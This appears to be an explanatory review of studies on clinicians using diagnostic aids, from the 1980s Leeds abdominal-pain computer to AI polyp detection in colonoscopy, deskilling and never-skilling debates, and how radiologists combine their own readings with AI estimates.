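*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a study of the system in eight hospitals, where more than 250 doctors used it. The study followed 16,737 patients and compared those seen before the system was introduced with those seen afterwards.

| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
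| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious errors of management | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths is small enough to be chance, but the other changes are too large for that. Surgeons also did fewer needless operations. Among patients with non-specific pain who came straight to the surgical wards, the proportion who had an operation fell from about 25% before the system arrived to about 10% afterwards. Operating sooner normally prevents some perforations but leads to more needless operations. Here both became rarer, so the doctors had probably become better at judging who needed surgery.

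At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into four groups to find out which part of the package mattered. Every group used the form. One used it alone, one also had the computer, one also received feedback on its performance, and one had all three. Before the trial, the first doctor's diagnosis was correct for 45.7% of patients. The figure was 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. With all three, every hospital averaged 68% or more.

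The form alone therefore produced 11 of the 19 points that doctors gained with the form and the computer together. Part of this gain may have come from some doctors writing down diagnoses they would previously have kept to themselves, rather than from better judgement. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%.

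The other 8 points came with the computer, but they don't show that the doctors learned from it. The computer's diagnosis was right for 68% of the patients whose data it analysed, so a doctor who copied it would have improved by about as much. Adams and colleagues considered the danger that doctors would "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their ability to decide. They thought this had not happened, because most users behaved responsibly and the few who disliked the system ignored it. To test this, they would have needed to measure how the doctors performed after the computer was withdrawn, as Wilson and colleagues did.

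The doctors may also have improved because they knew researchers were watching them (the Hawthorne effect). Adams and colleagues argue that a staggered design at four hospitals corrected for this. A staggered design can rule out a change that affects every hospital at the same time, such as a new national policy, but doctors know that researchers are studying them no matter when the study starts. Liu and colleagues add that the hospitals followed different protocols, so the trial was in effect eight separate studies and its combined figures are hard to interpret.

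### The patients of one London hospital

Whipps Cross Hospital in London supplied almost a third of the patients in the 1986 trial. Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992), in *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, analysed 5,193 patients from one hospital. The main benefit was that junior doctors in the emergency department recognised non-specific pain early, so the hospital admitted fewer patients and surgeons performed fewer operations that found nothing wrong.

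Liu and colleagues recalculated the results for each of the four groups of doctors in this study.

| What the doctors had | Patients | Appendicitis recognised by the first doctor | Patients admitted | Operations that found nothing, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,610 | 29 of 102 (28%) | 42.8% | 1.9 |
| Form | 1,598 | 39 of 92 (42%) | 38.2% | 1.5 |
| Form and computer | 986 | 35 of 73 (48%) | 38.5% | 1.2 |
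| Form, computer and monthly feedback meetings | 999 | 26 of 57 (46%) | 34.2% | 1.2 |

Doctors with the computer's predictions admitted the same share of patients as doctors with the form alone. Those who also attended monthly meetings about their results admitted about 4 in 100 fewer. The computer group recognised slightly more cases of appendicitis than the form group, but the difference was about four patients and could easily be due to chance.

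This was a weak test of the predictions because doctors with access to the computer used it for only half of the eligible patients, and had its output before making their own diagnosis for 39%. It might have made more difference if they had used it more.

Another weakness of the comparison between the form and nothing is that the group with nothing appears to come from before the system arrived, although Liu and colleagues describe the study as a randomised trial with 40 doctors in four groups. Adams and colleagues report that Whipps Cross saw 1,611 patients in that earlier period and admitted 689 of them. The group with nothing has 1,610 patients and 689 admissions. The other three groups add up to 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, which are exactly the hospital's totals for the period with the system. If the groups do come from different periods, the Hawthorne effect or a change in patients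 could explain some of the gap between doctors with the form and doctors without it. The comparisons among the three groups with the form don't have this problem.

Liu and colleagues also object to overall accuracy as a measure of diagnosis, and the Whipps Cross figures show why. Of the 1,611 patients seen before the system arrived, 1,085 turned out to have non-specific pain. A doctor who gave everyone that diagnosis would have been right 67% of the time, about as often as the best-supported doctors in the 1986 trial, but would have missed every case of appendicitis. The Whipps Cross doctors were not doing this, since they recognised more appendicitis after the form arrived. But overall accuracy can rise partly because doctors choose the most common diagnosis more often, much as GPs can move closer to QCancer by lowering every estimate.

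Wellwood and colleagues recommended that hospitals record the clinical data on structured sheets. Liu and colleagues estimated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer.

### Teaching away from the patient

Other evidence suggests that doctors can benefit from the computer without consulting it about each patient. de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared three kinds of support for inexperienced doctors at Whipps Cross and at Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire, with 12,506 patients in all: the form alone, the form with the computer's analysis of each patient, and the form with a computer teaching package. All three helped. Doctors given the computer's analysis did better than those with the form alone, and those given the teaching package did at least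 as well as those given the analysis.

This is the best evidence from the Leeds work that doctors learned more than how to fill in a form. Doctors with the teaching package had no computed answer to copy, so the extra improvement had to come from their own judgement. It fits the experiment in which medical students who practised on correct probabilities became better at ranking patients' risk. The researchers studied groups of doctors in specified periods, though, so differences between the groups or periods could have contributed. De Dombal and colleagues were also evaluating their own system, and in Liu and colleagues' review such tools did better when their developers tested them.

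### When the computer was less accurate than the doctors

Using the Leeds computer did not always improve doctors' own diagnoses. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program and an amended version on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original was right for 48% to 59% of patients and the amended version for 56% to 62%, while the clinicians' accuracy stayed constant at 65%. Sutton concluded that systems of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

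The gap between 91.5% in Leeds and 48% in Scotland has several likely causes. Hasman points out that GPs send different kinds of patients to different hospitals, which changes how common each condition is, and that doctors in different places understand the same terms differently. Either difference could make a program inaccurate in a new place, as with the kidney model whose estimates were too high for a local clinic. Liu and colleagues found that the decision tools they reviewed also did much better in tests at the hospitals that developed them than in tests elsewhere.

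Sutton's results make it harder to argue that doctors outside Leeds improved by absorbing the computer's probabilities. Doctors who moved towards the diagnoses of a program less accurate than they were would, on average, get worse. Yet in another 1989 article, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton accepted that patients did better after the system arrived. He attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some to feedback on doctors' results, and argued that future work should concentrate on those instead of the computer.

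This conclusion is probably too strong for Leeds, where the computer was more accurate than the senior clinicians, so doctors had something to learn from it. The 1986 trial and the teaching study also found gains beyond those from the form. But both came from de Dombal's group, and the Whipps Cross figures show no clear benefit from adding predictions to the form. So there is better evidence that the form and the feedback helped doctors than that the computer's probabilities did.

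### What the reversion shows

If the doctors had mainly become more disciplined, that would explain why the gains disappeared. A tired doctor at night may skip questions that no form requires, and a doctor who no longer hears about mistakes has less reason to be careful. Knowledge of probabilities should fade more slowly. Researchers could have tested this by switching off the computer's output while doctors kept filling in the form and hearing about their results. If accuracy had held, the predictions had not been sustaining it. An immediate drop would have meant that doctors had been depending on the predictions, and a gradual drop would have meant that they were forgetting what they had learned.

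Doctors also gave up the system voluntarily. Liu and colleagues report that at one of the hospitals in the 1986 trial, doctors used the computer for 64% of patients at first and eventually for only 10%. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that began trials of the system in 1987. After 12 months, only two still used it routinely. Hasman blames the time it took, about five minutes a patient on a desktop computer, too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. If the gains last only while the feedback continues, most hospitals that bought the system would have lost them within a few years.

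Losing a gain is different from deskilling, which may have happened to some endoscopists in a recent study of colonoscopy. In Wilson's study, accuracy rose from 73% to 84% and then moved back towards 73%. Doctors who ended up at 73% would have lost the gain but been no worse than when they started. They could still have been less accurate than colleagues who never had the computer, if those colleagues had improved with experience. Wilson and colleagues had no such comparison group, but their results show no sign that doctors fell below their starting point.

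The Leeds system may have protected doctors' skills because it could not calculate anything until a doctor had questioned and examined the patient and recorded the findings. Doctors therefore kept practising the hardest parts of the job. An algorithm that reads a scan or health record directly doesn't require this, so its users have more opportunity to fall out of practice.

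## Does routine AI use leave clinicians worse without it than before?

Routine AI use may leave clinicians worse without it, at least at finding growths during a colonoscopy. Polish doctors who had used an AI detection tool for about three months found fewer precancerous growths when it was off than they had before it was introduced. A later Norwegian study tested doctors after the tool was permanently removed and found no clear loss. Both studies concern spotting growths on a screen, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for clinicians who estimate risk.

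### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. Adenomas are growths in the lining that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

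In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. The tool marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. It switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

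The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that, when doctors were getting used to the tool. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

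The rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | Before the AI arrived | After, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression to the mean would explain the overall fall only if the centres as a group had happened to start with a good quarter.

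A few doctors also account for much of the result. The five female endoscopists' adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients. About 26 of those would have been the women's patients, although the women did only 27% of the later colonoscopies. The study covers many patients but only 19 doctors, and any change in habit would be in the doctors, so the interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

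### Other explanations for the fall

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique written for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) is most concerned that the earlier and later patients may have differed. The later patients were younger (a median age of 59, against 62) and more of them were men, but these differences are too small to explain the six-point fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by 29 points to cause that fall. It probably dropped by 5 to 10 points, which would lower the detection rate by one or two points, and the extra men should have raised the rate a little.

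Unrecorded differences between the two periods are harder to dismiss. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the data, including those done with the AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were not necessarily busier overall, because they had stopped doing screening examinations.

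Zhou also points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the colon while removing the scope. Doctors who hurry find less. They might have hurried because they had more patients to see, which would not be the AI's fault, or because the AI had made them less careful, in which case shorter withdrawals would be how the deskilling happened. Withdrawal times alone could not have shown which explanation was right, but they would have shown whether doctors had sped up.

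The colonoscopies done with the AI allow a rough check, little used by critics, on whether doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced. A randomised trial of the same tool had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same here, doctors who had lost no skill would have found adenomas in about 21% of the later patients without it. The rate in the later patients examined without it was 22.4%. These figures fit a change in the patients with no loss of skill, but they also fit a general loss of care that affected doctors whether or not they were using the tool.

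Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently. They suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had used it on other days and become worse without it. A much larger study makes it unlikely that this explains all of the gain. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where researchers randomised whole facilities. Detection rose by 4 points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not use it. Using the tool cannot have deskilled doctors at hospitals that didn't have it. Still, 4 points is about half the gain in the randomised trials that Zhou cites, so those trials may have exaggerated the benefit to some extent.

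### Did the doctors miss anything important?

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that other results from the same study are "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". They note that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer.

The statistically non-significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy is weak evidence against deskilling. The number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is close to the 21% drop in the detection rate. It missed significance because the count varies so much from patient to patient.

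The rate of advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, and doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after. But advanced adenomas are mostly large, and a doctor who searched less carefully would miss small, flat growths first. The counts are also too small to rule out a fall of nearly half in advanced adenomas.

The average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one is slight evidence against deskilling. It was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If doctors had begun to miss individual adenomas at random, it should have fallen. Patients with one adenoma would often have dropped out of the detection rate, but patients with three would usually have stayed in it with only one or two recorded. A steady average would be expected if fewer of the later patients had adenomas, or if doctors had searched some patients thoroughly and others hardly at all.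 The margin of error is wide enough to allow for a modest fall.

In their reply to letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called the work hypothesis-generating and said that new trials must determine whether the effect is real, but they did not withdraw their interpretation. They had argued in the original article that doctors with decades of experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for any reason other than AI use.

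van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of those letters, accept the fall but prefer to call it skill reallocation. In their view, doctors who can count on the AI to flag growths may practise that part of the job less and pay more attention to exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish researchers did not measure those other skills, so nobody knows whether patients got anything in return for the lower detection rate.

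### What happened after the AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

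| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found more polyps with the AI. After the AI was removed, their odds of finding one were almost the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their raw detection rate was higher in this last phase, at 36.3%, probably because their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. The experienced doctors did not detectably gain or lose. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged.

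Pedersen and colleagues had expected the AI to teach doctors something that would last, but the trial found neither a lasting gain nor a clear loss of skill. It does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which limits what their results can show. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by then. If they would have improved over that time without using AI, their unchanged result hides a loss, but the trial had no group without AI to test this.

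Pedersen and colleagues favour timing among several possible explanations for the difference between the two studies. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who has the tool on Monday but not on Tuesday may keep waiting for it to mark something, and that habit may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the loss is real but temporary, and it matters most in hospitals where the AI is available only on some days or in some rooms.

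The outcome measures also differ. The Norwegian researchers counted only polyps that the doctor estimated to be 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish rate included adenomas of any size. If doctors began to miss tiny adenomas, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian one would barely change. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have mostly ignored the AI, since it did not improve their detection, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

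A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists who worked with and without AI over three years. Their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors with high detection rates improved. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, and the groups of patients may not have been comparable. In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for doctors to need the AI's help, and that the groups probably differed in unmeasured ways. This defence of the AI is plausible, but the same differences would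 weaken the comparison of adenoma detection.

### Skills that trainees never acquire

A trainee who uses AI from the first day may never acquire the skill that an experienced clinician stands to lose. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) calls this "never skilling". *AI as Teammate* notes that deskilling is more visible than never skilling, because the clinician once passed an assessment and now does worse on it. A trainee has no earlier result for comparison. Detecting never skilling therefore requires testing trainees who learned with AI against trainees who learned without it, with both groups working unaided.

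*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of deskilling. It compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to inspect the colon in detail. The AI tool was from the same product line as the one in the Polish deskilling study.

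The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees elsewhere. If doctors with identical training typically differ from the average by 5 points, two groups of three would differ by at least 5.3 points about one time in five by chance. The result is encouraging, but it may only reflect better endoscopists in one group.

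*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these doctors detected more adenomas while the AI was on. It names their unaided performance after training as the priority question for research. A randomised trial listed on Syfrah will provide better evidence on this question by comparing how many adenomas trainees miss at the end of their first year, when trained with or without AI, and again after the groups swap.

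Small studies of other skills also tend to find that trainees can learn from AI. In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026), 12 radiology residents in three groups of four learned to classify breast ultrasounds. Those who practised with a computer aid averaged 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot. Those who had followed an AI's on-screen guidance still did better than the control group on six measures when the guidance was off. These studies used AI for teaching, whereas hospitals usually install it to get the work done.

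*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) pooled four randomised trials of AI aids for reading images, with 176 students in total. Students with the aids had better clinical skills on average, but the interval ranged from moderate harm to very large benefit.

Evidence that AI hinders learning comes mainly from outside medicine. Lenharo's *Nature* article *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task that required them to learn something new. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 305 people worked through problems, some with an AI for the first 12. After losing access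 to the AI, those who had used it solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. More people had dropped out of the control group than the AI group, which may have left the control group with stronger participants and exaggerated the difference.

Skipping is a loss of effort rather than of knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar in endoscopists, whom they describe as becoming "less motivated, less focused". A medical trainee who always has a language model available could lose both effort and knowledge. So far, trials with medical students have mostly measured what they can do with the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with ChatGPT gave the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and students without it in 32.4%. This shows how much ChatGPT helped, but not how well the students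 who used it would diagnose without it afterwards.

### Does this apply to estimating risk?

The colonoscopy results are only partly relevant to risk predictors, because the detection tool marks the screen and gives no probability. Endoscopists have no figure to move their own estimates towards and see no weights to learn. An endoscopist who relied on the tool would probably still recognise an adenoma when looking straight at one, but might look at less of the lining. In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, and describe such doctors as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". Budzyń and colleagues cite a similar finding from breast screening, where physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

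A GP who uses QCancer asks about symptoms, orders a blood test for anaemia and enters the findings, rather than searching a screen. The calculator only turns those findings into a number. GPs seldom did that before calculators existed, so they have less of this skill to lose, but they could lose the habit of asking about symptoms. The Leeds form may have protected that habit, whereas an algorithm that takes its data directly from the health record would not.

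Judgement may be no safer than searching when people rely on automation. Margondai and colleagues summarise research on airline pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń's team, in their reply to the letters, cite another aviation study in which manual skills did decline. By contrast, Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. The effect probably depends on how much of the thinking is left to the user.

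Nobody has yet taken a risk predictor away from clinicians after months of use and tested the estimates they make alone. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. It missed the Norwegian trial, but that trial is also about colonoscopy. No comparable studies have appeared yet for breast screening, heart tracings or diagnosis with language models.

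Research on probability judgement covers much shorter exposures and has found no sign of deskilling. In the QCancer experiment, GPs' estimates moved slightly closer to the algorithm's, and medical students who practised with correct probabilities became better at ranking patients. But both groups kept making their own estimates, whereas a doctor with a calculator might stop.

Experience seems to affect how clinicians use AI, both in reading images and in predicting risk. In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) found that senior residents detected 64.1% of cancers with AI and 55.4% without it. Consultants detected only 2 points more with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), Zhu, Sui and colleagues watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians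 use a risk predictor that displayed the factors behind its estimate. Junior clinicians used it to structure their analysis, while senior ones examined the data more actively and challenged the predictor's reasoning. Clinicians' diagnoses were about as accurate with the predictor as without it, but they felt more confident using it.

Juniors and experts seem to face different risks. Juniors gain more from AI, so they have more to lose when it is off, and they may never have practised without it. Experts gain less and check its output more, but they have a skill to lose, and the only clinical evidence of an actual decline comes from 19 expert endoscopists in Poland. The evidence doesn't show that either group is safe.

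How long people use a tool may matter more than either colonoscopy study could show. Lenharo describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time their firm took away an automated system they had used for more than ten years. In radiotherapy, staff interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* said they had become slower at planning treatment by hand. One doctor makes at least one plan a week without the AI to keep in practice. These are people's own accounts, but they concern years of use, whereas the Polish doctors had the tool for about three months.

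If risk predictors deskill clinicians, the clinicians' estimates should change differently than if they were converging on the algorithm's. Suppose an algorithm gives four patients risks of 2, 5, 10 and 30 in 100, and a GP used to say 6, 9, 14 and 34, each 4 points higher. A GP who learned from the algorithm would close that gap. A GP who had lost the habit of estimating might say 15 for all four, no longer able to work out a number from what they knew about each patient. The GP's average distance from the algorithm would grow from 4 points to about 11, and the GP could no longer tell which patient was at highest risk.

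## What is lost when clinician and algorithm make the same mistakes?

Clinicians who learn from a good algorithm judge risk better but are often less able to catch the algorithm's mistakes, because they come to make the same ones. Error correlation measures how much clinician and algorithm err on the same patients and in the same direction. It is 0 when the algorithm's errors don't help predict the clinician's, and 1 when the two sets of errors rise and fall together.

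Suppose an algorithm that reads kidney scans is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and a doctor reading alone is wrong about 20. The clinic orders a reliable test whenever the two disagree. After two years with the algorithm, the doctor is wrong about only 12 patients in 100, but the algorithm is also wrong about 9 of those 12.

| Per 100 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 12 |
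| Algorithm wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Disagreements, which lead to a further test | 26 | 4 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 2 | 9 |

The correlation between the doctor's errors and the algorithm's has risen from 0 to 0.8. The doctor used to catch eight of the algorithm's ten errors and now catches one. The clinic also does 22 fewer tests per 100 patients, so if the test is invasive and the errors are minor, the clinic may prefer the new arrangement.

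### The variance of a combined estimate

With probabilities, clinician and algorithm can each be wrong by a little or a lot, and a team can combine their estimates as a weighted average:

combined estimate = w × clinician's estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

If both are right on average, the variance of an estimate is its average squared error. Take an algorithm with a variance of 1, which typically misses by about 1 percentage point, and a clinician with a variance of 4, who typically misses by about 2. Writing A and C for the two variances and r for the error correlation, the variance of the combined estimate is:

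variance = w²C + (1 − w)²A + 2w(1 − w) × r × √(A × C)

The last term is the extra error caused by shared mistakes. It disappears when r is 0, because the clinician's error is then as likely to offset the algorithm's as to add to it.

If the clinician's and the algorithm's errors are unrelated, a plain average of their estimates (w = 0.5) has a variance of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. That is worse than the algorithm's own variance of 1, because the average gives too much weight to the clinician, who is less accurate. The best weighting gives the clinician 20% and has a variance of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.80, which is better than either alone.

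Suppose the clinician's judgement moves closer to the algorithm's, which cuts the variance of the clinician's errors to 1.5 and raises their correlation with the algorithm's errors to 0.8. The last row of the table shows a clinician who improved just as much without picking up the algorithm's errors, for example by following up patients' outcomes.

| | Clinician alone | Algorithm alone | Plain average | Best weighting | Clinician's share in the best weighting |
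|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before convergence | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| After convergence | 1.5 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Same improvement, errors still unrelated | 1.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 40% |

Convergence makes the clinician much more accurate, but it raises the error of the best possible team from 0.80 to 1.00, which is no better than the algorithm alone. The error of a team that only averages the two judgements still falls, from 1.25 to 1.11, because the clinician's improvement outweighs the effect of the shared mistakes.

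The plain average is probably closer to what happens in clinics, because clinicians don't know either variance and so can't work out the best weights. GPs in the QCancer experiment gave the two figures roughly equal weight on average, though many answers repeated one or the other. When clinicians keep their own figure, convergence reduces the error variance from 4 to 1.5.

### Blending an opinion or replacing it

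A clinician can move towards an algorithm without making the best possible team any worse. Suppose the clinician in the example predicts the algorithm's estimate perfectly and starts to give the midpoint between that and their own original estimate. Their error variance falls to 1.25 and the error correlation rises to 0.45. The best weighting of clinician and algorithm still gives an error variance of 0.80, because the clinician's original estimate can be recovered from the midpoint and the algorithm's estimate. A plain average of the two now gives 0.81.

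The second row of the table, by contrast, describes a clinician whose estimate is almost exactly the algorithm's plus some random scatter (variance 1.5, correlation 0.8). This clinician no longer contributes any information the algorithm lacked, so a colleague who has already seen the algorithm's figure learns almost nothing more by asking them.

The harm therefore depends on whether clinicians keep using their own information as their judgements converge with the algorithm's. A GP who learns from QCancer that anaemia matters more than they thought loses nothing if they still worry about the patient who never normally complains. But if they stop noticing who complains and who doesn't, they lose information that reweighting the other findings can't recover. The GP experiment couldn't distinguish these two kinds of convergence, because its vignettes contained only findings that QCancer uses.

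### How radiologists combine their reading with an AI's

The best weighting is of little practical use if doctors can't approximate it. Experiments lasting a few sessions show how doctors handle the overlap between their own opinion and an algorithm's.

For the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality. For some patients they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the image.

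The AI's discrimination was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's estimate with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add. But when the radiologists saw the AI's estimates and combined the two themselves, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's and their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, cut their average error by 4%.

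Agarwal and colleagues explain the failure with a model of how people update a probability:

log-odds of final estimate = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds of own reading)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up. A radiologist who combined the two sources perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), and would count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it added to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by four. The final estimate should be 80%, but with a b of 0.26 it is only 59%.

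The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image and a shadow on the lung tends to raise both estimates. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% chance of the abnormality, and the AI gives 30%. The radiologist should probably lower their estimate, because the AI's lower figure comes from the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the AI as a separate source would instead raise it, because 30% is three times the usual rate.

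Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen to a radiologist who ignored the overlap.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | 11.1 points smaller |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | 3.3 points larger |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | 4.3 points larger |

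The AI made no difference on average because the gains in the first group almost exactly offset the losses in the other two.

The findings call for caution because no definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the truth, so any mistake that all five shared counted as correct. The results held up under several other definitions of the truth, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions. Agarwal and colleagues also did not register the updating model in advance. It fits their results well but has not yet been tested on new ones.

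The overlap in this experiment came from the shared image, not from convergence. Thirty-three of the radiologists read the same patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, sometimes with the AI's figures and sometimes without. The figures changed their estimates in the session where they saw them, but had no detectable effect on how they read the same patients later. This is mild evidence against convergence from a few exposures, though it mainly shows that the radiologists did not remember particular figures.

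Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be better to send most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. If a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, radiologists should read about half of the patients' scans, mostly unaided. The plan depends on radiologists doing better than the AI where the AI is uncertain, as they did here. If radiologists came to judge scans as the AI does and were uncertain about the same patients, there would be less reason to send them those patients.

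### Doctors who knew about the overlap and ignored it

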